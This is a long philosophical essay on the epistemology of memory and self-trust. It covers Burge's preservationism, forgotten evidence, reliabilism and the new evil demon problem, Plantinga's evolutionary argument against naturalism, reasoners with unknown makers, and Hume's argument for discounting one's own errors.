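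The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) gave an early argument for this kind of trust, though he aimed it at people who distrusted the senses. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he imagines a sceptic who tells him to give up every belief that does not rest on reason. Reid answers that the same craftsman made both reason and perception. If the craftsman gave him one faulty article, he might have given him another, so trusting reason alone is arbitrary. Reid's alternative, quoted in Etchegaray's *Reid on Our Mental Constitution*, is that our nature leads us to believe certain principles, which we have to take for granted in everyday life without being able to give a reason for them.

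The same argument applies to memory. A mathematician might accept whatever she sees clearly but want a guarantee before she accepts what she remembers. She cannot defend this by claiming that her insight has a better origin than her memory, because she knows no more about the origin of one than of the other. She might say that her memory is wrong more often, but she knows about most of those mistakes only because she remembers them.

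Reid's argument shows that the faculties deserve equal trust, but it leaves open the possibility that they deserve none. Descartes feared this, since one bad maker could have left them all unreliable. In his later *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid concedes that no argument could persuade a sceptic who held that all our powers of reasoning and judging are deceptive by nature.

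### What the premise is on Friday

Suppose a mathematician proves on Monday that a whole number must be even if its square is even. Any odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd, so only an even number can have an even square. On Friday she uses this lemma (a minor result that helps to prove a bigger one) to show that no fraction equals the square root of two. If p/q were such a fraction, p² would equal 2q² and so would be even. She writes "so p is even" and carries on, remembering the lemma but not its proof.

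The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that someone who has to rely on memory during a proof is using premises about what she happens to remember. Her proof then does not give her *a priori* knowledge, which is knowledge that rests on reason and not on experience. On this account, her support for the lemma on Friday is an argument something like this:

1. I remember having proved the lemma.
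2. When I remember having proved something, it is usually true.
3. So the lemma is probably true.

The premises are about one person's past and how well her memory works, so her knowledge of the lemma now depends partly on facts about herself that she learned from experience.

Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, rejects this account. He begins with Descartes' chain of deductions in the *Rules* and distinguishes relying on memory from using premises about memory. When the mathematician writes "so p is even", her premise is the lemma itself, which is only about numbers. Burge writes that memory "supplies the propositions that serve as links in the demonstration itself" (quoted in Christensen and Kornblith 1997, *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*). It keeps them available with the force they had when she first judged them true. He calls memory in this role *purely preservative*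 because it adds nothing to her support for the lemma, so if that support was a priori on Monday, it still is on Friday.

Burge's main argument is that, on Chisholm's account, Monday's proof would also depend on a premise about memory. That proof took perhaps a minute, and by the last line the mathematician was relying on her memory of the first. If relying on memory always brought in a premise about memory, all reasoning would depend on such premises, because all reasoning takes time. Burge finds this unacceptable. The three-line argument above also takes time, so anyone who needed it would presumably need another argument to support her memory of its first line.

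Burge thinks memory can err, and a priori support in his sense can fail to lead to the truth. If the mathematician has a special reason to distrust her memory, such as a recent concussion, she needs premises about it. Otherwise, according to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge holds that the support for what memory keeps does not depend on how reliably memory keeps it.

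Christensen and Kornblith object to Burge's view with the case of Annie, who remembers Pythagoras' theorem but not how she learned it. She may have proved it, taken her teacher's word for it, or believed another student after considering whether he was lying. If her belief is no longer a priori even though she once proved it, then relying on preservative memory does make a difference, which Burge denies. If it is a priori however she learned it, then so is most of what anyone remembers, including her belief that George Washington was president.

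The remaining option is that whether she knows the theorem a priori depends on how she learned it. In that case two people could share all their present beliefs, reasons and abilities, yet only one would know the theorem a priori, because she did a proof twenty years ago. Christensen and Kornblith admit that this objection is not decisive. It will trouble those who think that a person's support must lie within her present mind, but Burge can accept the result, which seems natural for a view on which memory preserves the support a proof gave.

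### Forgotten evidence

Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman made philosophers aware that people, like Annie, often forget their original evidence for a belief and still seem reasonable in holding it. The *problem of forgotten evidence* is to explain what then gives the belief its *justification*, the kind of support that makes a belief reasonable to hold.

The most popular answer is *preservationism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* separates two claims that share this name. One is that a belief that was justified when it entered memory stays justified unless a reason for doubt turns up. The other is that memory can never create justification. Someone can hold either without the other. Goldman's *reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if it was formed and kept by a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This leads to the first claim,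 provided that memory is reliable.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman think the mathematician's present evidence is enough to justify her belief in the lemma. She has forgotten Monday's proof, but she seems to remember the lemma. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* explains their view, she also has reason to think that she usually forms beliefs carefully and that her memory is fairly accurate. This works well while she is thinking about the lemma, but it is harder to explain why her belief is still justified when she is asleep or busy. Conee and Feldman suggest that being able to recall the lemma is enough, but critics ask why an ability she is not using should count as evidence.

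Matthew McGrath's *Memory and epistemic conservatism* (2007) defends a simpler answer, *conservatism*, on which believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it, as long as she has no reason to stop. Michael Huemer makes justification depend both on whether she had good grounds for adopting the belief and on whether she has been reasonable in retaining it since. In his view, her seeming to remember it makes it reasonable to retain. *The justification of memory beliefs* (Bruneau 2012) defends a similar combination.

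### A flawed proof, and no proof

Everyone agrees that the mathematician may rely on the lemma on Friday if Monday's proof was sound. The views differ on whether she may rely on it if the proof was flawed and she cannot tell.

Suppose that on Monday she reasoned that every even number has an even square, and concluded that every number with an even square is even. The conclusion is true, but she confused a statement with its converse. By the same reasoning, every even number would be a multiple of four, because every multiple of four is even. Her argument seemed like a proof, and by Friday she has forgotten it, so her state of mind is the same as if she had proved the lemma.

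Thomas Kelly argues that the difference matters by comparing two diners who each work out a 20 per cent tip. One starts with a bill of $15.50, takes ten per cent, doubles it and correctly concludes that the tip is $3.10. The other starts with $13.50, makes a serious error and reaches the same figure. Both then forget the original bill. Kelly thinks only the first diner is justified in believing the answer, although the two now have the same beliefs and experiences. If he is right, the mathematician who confused the lemma with its converse has no justification on Friday. Preservationists who also deny that memory creates justification can agree, and so can Huemer, provided that her mistake gave her no adequate grounds on Monday. Conee and Feldman, and also McGrath, hold that what she has now is enough to justify her belief.

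Frise (2026), in *Justifying Memory*, argues that history does not directly matter to justification. His argument, in the part called *About Time (and Place and Memory)*, compares past reasoning with future reasoning. Nobody thinks a diner has justification for her answer before she calculates it just because she is about to calculate it correctly. If the past matters and the future does not, something must explain the difference, and Frise finds nothing that does. The obvious explanation is causation, since Monday's reasoning caused Friday's belief and next week's reasoning did not. Frise replies that causes help determine whether a person holds a belief *because of* her good reasons, but not whether she has good reasons. He also asks why justification should pass only from cause to effect.

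For a proof, that last question has a fairly good answer. Reasoning can produce a conclusion only if it has already happened, so it isn't arbitrary for preservationists to credit the mathematician only with work she has done. Frise is more persuasive about what she should do on Friday. She cannot tell which Monday she had, so it would be odd to blame her for using the lemma in one case and praise her for using it in the other.

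Suppose instead that she never proved the lemma. She guessed it in a seminar, and by Friday she has forgotten that it was a guess and it feels like an established result. Preservationists who deny that memory creates justification apply the rule "garbage in, garbage out": forgetting where a guess came from cannot make it justified. Feldman and McGrath reply that she has no reason left to abandon the lemma or suspend judgement, and some reason to believe it, because she seems to remember it.

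Jennifer Lackey argues that memory can create justification, and that forgetting can restore it. Suppose the mathematician proves the lemma correctly on Monday, and on Wednesday a colleague tells her, wrongly, that he has found a counterexample. She has no answer but goes on believing the lemma. By Friday she has forgotten the conversation. Her belief was justified on Monday, lost its justification on Wednesday and apparently has it again on Friday, though she has learned nothing new in its favour. Thomas Senor replies to such cases that memory only kept the support from the proof, which the objection no longer cancels once she has forgotten it. This seems right about the lemma, because forgetting an objection to a guess would do much less to justify the guess.

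In another of Lackey's cases, a driver named Clifford passes some roadworks while thinking about other things. When a friend later asks whether construction has begun, he remembers seeing it and believes for the first time that it has. Memory produces a new justified belief here, but Sven Bernecker points out that the reason for it came from what Clifford saw.

### When memory rebuilds what it keeps

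Preservationism suggests that memory works like an archive, from which people take out what they put in. Psychologists have largely given up this picture. They think people select, combine and fill in information both when they store it and when they recall it. *Cartesian Critters Can't Remember* (Curry 2018) argues that Descartes himself thought of remembering as reconstructing an idea and recognising it as a reconstruction.

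Christensen and Kornblith use this research against Burge. They imagine Sophie and Sam, who both remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both originally had good reasons for believing this but have forgotten them. Sophie still remembers it only because it fits with other things she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings. Sam still remembers it only because it fits with a crackpot's book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb but does not mention who reached America first. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. If they are right, the support for a remembered belief depends partly on the other beliefs that keep it in memory, so memory is not purely preservative.

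The mathematician may likewise remember her lemma because it fits with her other beliefs about odd and even numbers. If she got some of those beliefs by trying examples on a calculator, her support for the lemma on Friday may come partly from experience, even though Monday's proof did not rely on it. Christensen and Kornblith do not claim that every mathematical memory is like this, and they say it would be hard to find out how many are. Lawlor, in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, thinks Burge can still be right if he describes a mechanism by which memory preserves content. She models this on anaphora, in which a word such as "it" gets its meaning from an earlier part of a sentence, and argues that a later thought can take its content from an earlier one in a similar way.

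Memory can be trustworthy even if it reconstructs what it recalls. Kourken Michaelian argues that memory remains reliable while generating new content, and Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann note that losing detail can make a belief more likely to be true. A mathematician who wrongly calculated a bound as seven, but remembers only that it is "less than ten", may be better off for forgetting the exact figure. But if remembering involves rebuilding, a maker could also plant a fault in that process. The mathematician might then prove a theorem correctly many times and later remember the same wrong version of it each time.

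### A world five minutes old

In 1921 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell raised a more drastic possibility, that the world came into existence five minutes ago, with people who seem to remember a much longer past. The mathematician would then seem to remember proving a lemma on a Monday that never happened. The lemma would still be true, since facts about even numbers do not depend on how old the world is, but memory could not have kept the support of a proof that never took place.

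The new mathematician seems just as reasonable as one with a real past, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that *only* preserved support counts. Conservatives also have a problem, because she has no earlier beliefs to continue when she comes into existence, and so they can explain her justification only from the next moment onwards. Huemer does better, because he allows memory to justify beliefs that are new to a person while denying that it improves an old guess.

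Philosophers have tried, with little success, to show that memory is reliable. Richard Brandt argued that only a largely accurate memory could explain why people have so many beliefs about the past that fit together. But Russell's hypothesis fits the same facts, and nobody can survey all those beliefs without relying on memory. Don Locke considered the reply that doubting memory is self-defeating, because the evidence that memory has failed comes from memory. That reply shows at most that the doubter must trust memory about some of its failures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Senor thinks most philosophers agree that no one has refuted Russell's hypothesis.

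Refuting it would not remove Descartes' doubt anyway, since that doubt remains even if the mathematician remembers Monday accurately.

### Trust as the default

Burge and the British philosopher Crispin Wright think that a reasoner may rely on her faculties without first ruling out such possibilities. They call this *entitlement*. For Burge, an entitlement is real support for a belief, which a person can have without being able to state or defend it. He thinks we are entitled to rely on "resources for reason", which include memory, perception and the word of other people, and that we need a defence only when something specific counts against them.

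Wright's version, in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), concerns what an inquiry takes for granted. The mathematician cannot do mathematics while doubting that she can follow a proof. Wright thinks she is entitled to trust such a presupposition if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure. This one easily meets the second condition, because she would have to follow an argument to defend it.

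Together, preservation and entitlement give a good answer to part of Descartes' argument. He claimed that on Friday the student has a reason to doubt her theorem and is not thinking of anything that outweighs it. A preservationist can reply that she does not have to be thinking of her support to have it, and a defender of entitlement can add that the mere possibility that her maker built her to err is not a reason to doubt. Neither reply gives her scientia, because entitlement lasts only until a good reason for doubt arises.

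Memory can also keep only the support that Monday's reasoning provided. Suppose the mathematician has a planted fault that makes her find it obvious that a statement implies its converse, so her bad argument for the lemma convinces her as much as the good one. Memory then has no support to preserve, unless an argument can give support just by seeming sound. In that case, memory also preserves support for her false belief that every even number is a multiple of four, which comes from the same fault.

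Entitlement does not protect her from this either. On Wright's conditions, a mathematician with the planted fault is as entitled to trust her reasoning as one without it, as long as neither has any sign of trouble. Both may be right to act on that trust, since neither could do better by refusing to reason, but being entitled to it gives neither of them evidence that she is the one without the fault.

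The view does give reasoners a rule for when to stop trusting a remembered conclusion. If a colleague shows the mathematician that she has for years confused statements with their converses, she can no longer rely on the remembered lemma, even if Monday's proof happened to be valid. She would have to prove it again and have someone else check the new proof for that mistake.

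## The view that trust depends on having been well made

A mathematician whose maker built a fault into her reasoning may be as entitled to trust that reasoning as a mathematician without the fault, but only the second reasons well. Some philosophers think that, because of this difference, only the second knows her theorems. On their view, a reasoner whose faculties work as they should knows what she remembers having proved, even if she cannot show that they work and has no idea what made her.

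The best-known view of this kind is Goldman's reliabilism, introduced in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). It requires beliefs to come from processes that tend to produce true beliefs. Goldman adjusts this requirement for deduction and memory because both start from beliefs the person already has. A flawless deduction from false premises can lead to a false conclusion, and a perfect memory preserves mistakes as well as truths. He therefore requires only that these processes usually give true results when they start from true beliefs. If the mathematician proved her lemma about even squares properly and has a good memory, her belief in it on Friday passes this test, regardless of how well she can defend it.

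The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks reliability is not enough for knowledge, because a process can be reliable by accident. He imagines a brain lesion that makes its victim believe, without evidence, that he has a brain lesion. The belief is bound to be true, but the victim does not know that he has a lesion. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga argues that knowledge requires a person's faculties to work as they are supposed to, in the kind of surroundings that suit them. The faculties must also be designed to produce true beliefs, and the design must be good enough to succeed most of the time.

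On both accounts, the atheist geometer knows his theorem if his mind works well. If Descartes was right about God, a truthful God made the atheist too, and gave him the same kind of mind as the believer. The atheist cannot answer the doubt about his maker, but on these accounts he does not need to. His assurance is conditional on his being well made, however, and he may have no way to tell whether he is.

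It can also be hard to say whether a reasoner is well made. The mathematician who finds it obvious that every statement implies its converse makes many valid deductions, so we can describe her lemma as the product of a mostly reliable process, or as the product of inferring a converse, which often goes wrong. Philosophers call the question of which description counts the *generality problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations like the present one. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge used both. Using both seems right for planted faults, since a good record elsewhere should not turn a bad inference into knowledge.

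### The deceived twin

In the early 1980s Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised an objection to reliabilism that philosophers now call the *new evil demon problem*. Suppose the mathematician has a twin with the same experiences and apparent memories, but a demon produces all of the twin's, and nothing around her is as it seems. Her senses are unreliable, so reliabilism implies that her beliefs about her surroundings are unjustified. Yet she seems as reasonable as the mathematician, who would believe the same things in her place.

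Some reliabilists accept that the twin's beliefs are unjustified. Others add that the twin herself is justified in holding them, and so evaluate the person separately from her beliefs. Goldman similarly distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which requires only that the person not be to blame for using an unreliable one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* also lists replies that change where reliability is measured. Goldman once proposed judging a process by how it performs in "normal worlds", worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. The twin's eyesight would do well there. Baysan argues that a demon's victim can have justified beliefs on the original theory, so reliabilists need no such change. One way to defend this is to treat reliability as a disposition. A glass wrapped in foam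 is still fragile even though it will not break, and good eyesight might likewise still be reliable even though a demon keeps it from succeeding.

These replies do little to answer Descartes' doubt, because this demon alters the twin's surroundings and leaves her mind alone. If she reasons about even numbers just as the mathematician does, her proof is equally good and her lemma is true. To give her false theorems, a maker would have to alter her reasoning, and the two would then no longer reason identically, even if it felt the same to both. If the maker had her confuse statements with their converses, for example, she would go on doing so in a normal world. She could still be blameless, but that would not make her conclusions true.

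*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues that radically different things can serve as evidence that justifies a belief. If so, a proof might justify one mathematician's belief in a theorem, while the mere impression of a proof justifies another's. This would explain why both seem reasonable, but an outsider choosing between their theorems would still want to know which mathematician had the proof.

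### Plantinga's argument from evolution

Reliabilists usually allow that a person can lose her justification by acquiring a *defeater*, a consideration that removes the support a belief would otherwise have. Even a well-made mathematician could therefore lose her knowledge of a theorem by acquiring evidence that she was badly made. Reliabilists and Descartes disagree about whether knowing nothing about her origin could have the same effect.

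Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, argues that a widely held view of our origin gives those who accept it a defeater for everything they believe. By *naturalism* he means the belief that there is no God or anything like God, and he calls a faculty reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs it produces are true. His argument runs as follows:

1. Given naturalism and evolution, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either low or *inscrutable*, meaning that we cannot estimate it.
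2. Someone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a defeater for her belief that her faculties are reliable.
3. She therefore has a defeater for every belief her faculties produce, which is every belief she has.
4. She cannot remove this defeater by argument, because she would have to use the same faculties to judge the argument.
5. Her beliefs include naturalism and evolution, so she cannot rationally accept the two together.

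Plantinga does not object to evolution itself, since God could have guided it to produce minds capable of knowledge. He thinks it undermines trust in those minds only if it was unguided. He adds that naturalists have no other serious account of how living things arose, so in his view they should give up naturalism.

Plantinga supports the first premise by arguing that natural selection acts on beliefs only through behaviour. He asks us to imagine creatures much like ourselves on another planet. If their beliefs do not cause their behaviour, or cause it only through their physical properties and not through their *content* (what the creature believes), selection does not affect whether the beliefs are true. He thinks that anyone who takes a belief to be a structure in the brain will find it hard to avoid this result.

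Even if content does matter, false beliefs can keep a creature alive. Plantinga's example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who sees a tiger coming. Paul might run because he thinks the tiger is a big friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes the best way to pet it is to run away. His false beliefs might also be systematic. If he thinks everything around him is a witch, he is wrong whenever he thinks "that witch is tall", but he can still find his way around.

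Plantinga combines these possibilities in a weighted average. Let R be the claim that the creatures' faculties are reliable, N naturalism, E evolution, and C the claim that the content of their beliefs helps to cause their behaviour. He puts the chance of C at 0.3, the chance of reliable faculties at 0.9 if C is true, and at 0.2 if it is false:

P(R | N&E) = (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.41

He calls the idea of an exact calculation "laughable" and offers the figures only as rough estimates. In a note he tries other figures. If C is as likely as not, the probability becomes 0.55, which is not low as he describes it (below 0.5). But nobody would rely on an instrument with a 0.55 chance of being any good, so a weaker premise would be enough for his argument. Nunley uses such a premise in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, claiming that we cannot reasonably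 think the probability *high*.

### Does selection favour true beliefs?

Many philosophers think it highly probable that unguided evolution would give us reliable faculties, and Plantinga names Karl Popper and W. V. Quine among them. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, accept that selection acts on behaviour but deny that this makes the truth of beliefs irrelevant. They compare truth to a barometer reading. A low reading is good evidence of rain tomorrow, but it is no further evidence for someone who already knows that a storm is coming. Similarly, once we know that some beliefs lead to helpful behaviour, their truth may add nothing to their chance of spreading, but true beliefs could still be more likely to lead to helpful behaviour.

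They also object that Plantinga counts every set of false beliefs he can think of as a rival to the true ones, although selection can act only on variants that occur. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. To show that Paul's strange beliefs were serious competitors, Plantinga would need evidence that some of our ancestors had minds that produced them.

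Plantinga also argues that if a belief is a brain structure, its physical properties explain why it is useful, and they would be just as useful if its content were false. He therefore gives each belief an even chance of being true. On that assumption, the chance that at least three quarters of a thousand independent beliefs are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. This argument does not depend on finding useful false beliefs.

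That tiny figure depends on the beliefs being independent, but beliefs that come from the same pair of eyes are not, since a creature that sees one tiger correctly will probably see the next one correctly too. Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, disputes the assumption that each belief has an even chance of being true. He argues that what a creature believes is conceptually linked to how it behaves, so selection can favour true beliefs even if their content causes nothing. If a certain brain state regularly sends thirsty creatures to the pond in the north, it would be strange to interpret that state as the belief that the only water lies to the south. If behaviour limits what a belief can be about in this way, then selecting for creatures that find water also selects for true beliefs about where water is.

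The critics seem right about beliefs concerning food, predators and everyday objects, but their case is weaker for abstract thought. Plantinga remarks that only "the occasional assistant professor of logic" needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive. Fitelson and Sober agree that a mind that works well on practical matters may do badly on theoretical ones, but point out that the same rule of inference can be useful for avoiding tigers and for doing physics. The mathematician's lemma needs only a few such rules. A hidden weakness is more likely to cause an error in a long proof in an unfamiliar field, and natural selection would have had little opportunity to remove it.

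### From a poor chance to a reason for doubt

Even if the first premise is true, the second needs an argument, because a claim that is improbable given some of a person's evidence may be probable given all of it. Fitelson and Sober note that a naturalist may have other grounds for trusting her faculties, or may regard that trust as needing no grounds. Michael Bergmann likewise argues that she can keep both her naturalism and her trust even if the probability is low. On inscrutable probabilities, Fitelson and Sober observe that most people who believe in special relativity could not say how probable it is given that birds fly, yet they do not give up the theory for that reason.

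Plantinga can fairly reply that the origin of an instrument has a great deal to do with whether it works, whereas birds have nothing to do with relativity. His example is a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of his products unreliable. A buyer who learns this cannot say how likely her thermometer is to be accurate, but she would be foolish to trust it. He also imagines a traveller who finds something like a radio on a distant planet. It emits English sentences about things she knows nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. Once she realises she has no idea what built the device or what it is for, she should stop believing the sentences.

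The thermometer's buyer has a positive reason for suspicion, because she knows its maker was a saboteur. The radio is closer to Descartes' case, because the traveller is merely ignorant. But she had no good reason to believe the radio to begin with. Someone who thinks, with Burge or Wright, that we are entitled to rely on reasoning by default will deny that reasoning starts out in the same position as a strange machine.

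Plantinga, in *It's No Illusion!*, uses a different comparison, with a drug he calls XX that destroys the reliability of memory, perception and reasoning in 95 per cent of those who take it. The other 5 per cent have a gene that blocks its effect. Suppose someone learns that she has taken XX, and then seems to get a call from her doctor saying she has the gene. Plantinga thinks the call should not reassure her, because she may be imagining it. He suggests looking at the case from outside. If we knew that Sam had taken XX and that he *thought* his doctor had called to say he had the gene, we would still not trust Sam.

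William Talbott replies that someone who has taken the drug might be able to tell whether it has worked from how well her experiences fit together. In his version, twenty scientists take the drug, and only one has the gene that blocks it. One of them, Helen, notices that the others seem to have forgotten their chemistry and to be seeing pink elephants, while she remembers her chemistry and sees no elephants. Talbott thinks this gives her good evidence that she has the gene. Plantinga answers that deluded people often have coherent beliefs. He says the chance that Helen would find her experiences coherent if the drug had worked is either about a half or something he can't estimate.

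How strongly coherent experiences support Helen's reliability depends on how likely she would be to have them if she were unreliable. Suppose she starts with a 5 per cent chance of being reliable, and her experiences would certainly seem coherent if she were. If they would seem coherent half the time even if she were not, noticing their coherence raises her chance to just under 10 per cent. If the drug leaves only one victim in a hundred with coherent experiences, her chance rises to 84 per cent. A planted fault that feels exactly like good reasoning would leave it at 5 per cent, because she would find everything coherent either way.

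Talbott is therefore right that coherence can be evidence, provided that the fault would disturb it. In Plantinga's comparison, everyone knows that XX harms nineteen people in twenty, presumably because someone reliable has tested it, but nobody has a similar figure for minds with unknown makers. The comparison shows that a *known* high risk of unreliability is a reason for doubt, but not that ignorance of the risk is one.

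Plantinga concedes that in practice Helen would go on assuming that her mind works, and asks what else she could do. His claim is about how she would think if only her faculties that aim at truth were operating, without the strong and useful tendency to trust oneself that everyone has.

### If the argument undermines itself

A naturalist who accepts Plantinga's argument and stops trusting her reasoning must also stop trusting the reasoning that led her to his premises, so she no longer has grounds for the doubt. If that restores her trust in her reasoning, the argument convinces her again.

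Fitelson and Sober make a related point using one of Plantinga's own principles: if a person rationally believes that her support for one claim derives from her support for another, the first claim cannot defeat the second. Many naturalists believe in evolution because they trust their faculties, so by this principle evolution cannot defeat that trust. The principle looks too strong, however, because a faculty can produce evidence against itself. Suppose someone reads, through her new glasses, a label saying that the glasses distort what she sees. Her only support for what the label says comes through the glasses, but she would still have reason to take them off and check.

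Plantinga can therefore say that he adopts the naturalist's trust in reason to show what follows from it. If his premises are right, she cannot keep accepting naturalism and evolution while trusting her own mind. But she can stop alternating between trust and doubt by rejecting a premise, and she may well be more confident that she can follow a simple proof than that Plantinga's probabilities are right.

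She can also doubt her faculties in general without doubting everything. Fitelson and Sober point out that someone who gives up the claim that at least 90 per cent of her beliefs are true may still think that at least half of them are. They also recommend judging reliability subject by subject. A person might reasonably trust her arithmetic more than her metaphysics.

Nor, in their view, does belief in God put the doubt to rest, because a theist faces the same difficulty as Descartes.

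### When the cause of a belief matters

Learning what caused a belief often gives no reason to doubt it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. This memory both explains his belief and gives his grounds for it. The mathematician can likewise say that she believes her lemma because she proved it, and being told so should not worry her.

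Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008) describes a less comfortable case, in which Fred discovers that if his parents had settled in a more conservative neighbourhood, he would have reached quite different political views on essentially the same evidence. His parents chose between the neighbourhoods by tossing a coin. The coin toss is not part of Fred's grounds for his views and has nothing to do with which political views are correct.

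On one view, Fred should be less confident if the discovery shows that he failed to meet his own standards of reasoning, for instance by agreeing with his neighbours to please them. If he weighed the evidence as he thinks people should, he can keep his view and count himself lucky to have grown up where he did. This is sensible advice against ordinary carelessness, but it doesn't guard against a planted fault. The mathematician who accepts converses may meet her own standards every time, because her maker put the error into them.

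Fred has also discovered that a version of himself with much the same evidence would disagree with him, and that a coin toss decided which version he became. This gives him some reason to ask whether his way of weighing evidence is any better than the other version's. The mathematician, who does not know what made her, could imagine a version of herself with different mathematical instincts, but until she learns that such a mind was a real alternative, she has only the possibility that Descartes started from.

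### Three reasoners and their makers

Suppose three reasoners have each proved the same theorem and forgotten the proof. Ann knows that her maker was competent and honest, Beth knows that hers was hostile, and Cass knows nothing about hers.

Ann has good reason to trust her theorem, though less than Descartes hoped for. Unlike his God, a competent maker can make mistakes, and an honest one may pass on his own mistaken beliefs. Ann also learned about her maker by using the mind he gave her. This circularity matters less to someone else who has checked the maker's work independently and wants to know whether to believe Ann.

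Beth's position depends on what her maker did. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which is a poor guide to the truth, from an *anti-reliable* one, which tends to give false answers. Suppose Beth learns that her judgements about which numbers are prime are usually false. She believes that 91 is prime, so she switches to believing that it is not. But if the warning applies to whatever she ends up believing about primes, she now has reason to switch back. Egan and Elga conclude that she can settle only on suspending judgement. An outsider could believe the opposite of whatever Beth first said, and would be right about 91, which is 7 times 13.

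A clever enemy might make Beth right almost all the time and wrong on the few questions where her errors served him. He probably would not make her wrong about everything, because she or someone else would soon notice. If she knows which questions he has targeted, she can suspend judgement about them and rely on the rest of her mind. Otherwise, she has to be less confident about everything. Egan and Elga say that, for a merely unreliable faculty, the size of this reduction should depend on how unreliable the faculty is and how good her other sources of information are. There is also a limit to how bad Beth can believe her mind to be, because if she thought that *all* her beliefs were probably false, that would include her belief that her maker was hostile.

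Cass has neither Ann's assurance nor Beth's warning. If reliabilists are right and she is well made, she knows her theorem just as Ann does. But if she also wants to decide how far to trust herself, she could try to estimate what kind of maker she had.

### Averaging over possible makers

Cass could list the kinds of maker she might have had, estimate how likely each would be to produce a reliable mind, and weight each estimate by how likely that kind of maker is:

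P(reliable) = the sum, over all kinds of maker, of P(reliable | maker) × P(maker)

Suppose she thinks that the chance of a reliable mind is 0.95 with a competent and honest maker, 0.5 with an indifferent one, such as a blind natural process, and 0.05 with a hostile one. Her credence (her degree of confidence) that she is reliable then depends on the weights she chooses:

| Weight on an honest maker | Weight on an indifferent maker | Weight on a hostile maker | Credence that she is reliable |
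|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Cass has no evidence to favour one row over another. If she gives them equal weight because she knows nothing, her credence depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she splits hostile makers into the malicious and the merely mischievous, gives all four kinds of maker equal weight and keeps 0.05 for each hostile kind. Her credence then falls from 0.50 to 0.39, although she has learned nothing. Fitelson and Sober complain more generally that nobody has found a consistent version of the principle that ignorance justifies equal probabilities.

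She is in *deep uncertainty*, meaning that she cannot defend any particular probabilities for the possibilities that matter. If she refuses to choose a row and continues to allow every set of weights, her credence could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. That range just repeats the lowest and highest estimates she started with, which are also guesses.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that rational people should take into account how they got their starting beliefs. As *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* recounts, the writer Wei Dai objected that this seems to require believing that a rational process created you, which is not always plausible. Hanson replied that it matters little whether your creator was rational, and that you should use the information you have about how you were created. This is good advice for Ann and Beth, who have such information, but not for Cass, who has none.

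Cass would also have to choose the weights and do the sum with the mind she is trying to assess. A hostile maker could have foreseen this and given her a strong sense that hostile makers are rare, and she would then arrive at 0.84 as confidently as if an honest maker had given her sound judgement. To the extent that both makers would lead her to the same figure, reaching it does not help her tell which one made her. A low figure would be no more trustworthy, since the same mind would have produced it, so the calculation gives her no good reason to abandon her theorem either.

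## The view that a reasoner should discount for its own errors

Cass, the reasoner who knew nothing about her maker, could not defend any figure for the chance that it had built her badly. But she may have a good idea of how often she makes ordinary mistakes, because she can check her old exam papers or count the times a colleague has corrected her. Many philosophers think she should treat her reasoning like a thermometer with a known error rate. On their view, she should work out what her evidence seems to show, then lower her confidence to allow for the chance that she has misjudged it.

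Long proofs need a larger allowance for error than short ones. Suppose the mathematician gets one step in a thousand wrong, and a slip at one step makes a slip at another no more or less likely. Her chance of getting n steps right is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.905 for a hundred steps and about 0.37 for a thousand. She has probably made a mistake somewhere in a proof of more than about 700 steps, although she is right to trust each step on its own.

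These figures can mislead. A proof with a wrong step may still reach a true conclusion, as the bad argument about even squares did. Slips also tend to cluster. If the mathematician errs only on the one day in ten when she is tired, and then gets one step in a hundred wrong, her average is still one in a thousand, but her chance of getting through a thousand steps in one day without a slip is about 0.90. Rereading also raises her chance of getting through a thousand steps, from 0.37 to 0.905 if her slips are independent and she catches nine in ten.

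### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that this kind of correction applies to all reasoning. Even in mathematics, he says, people can make mistakes in applying infallible rules. He describes reason as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", though other causes sometimes prevent that effect. A careful person therefore checks each judgement against the record of how often her understanding has deceived her.

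Hume thinks mathematicians already discount for their own errors. No mathematician fully trusts a proof he has only just found. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. Merchants likewise rely on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill.

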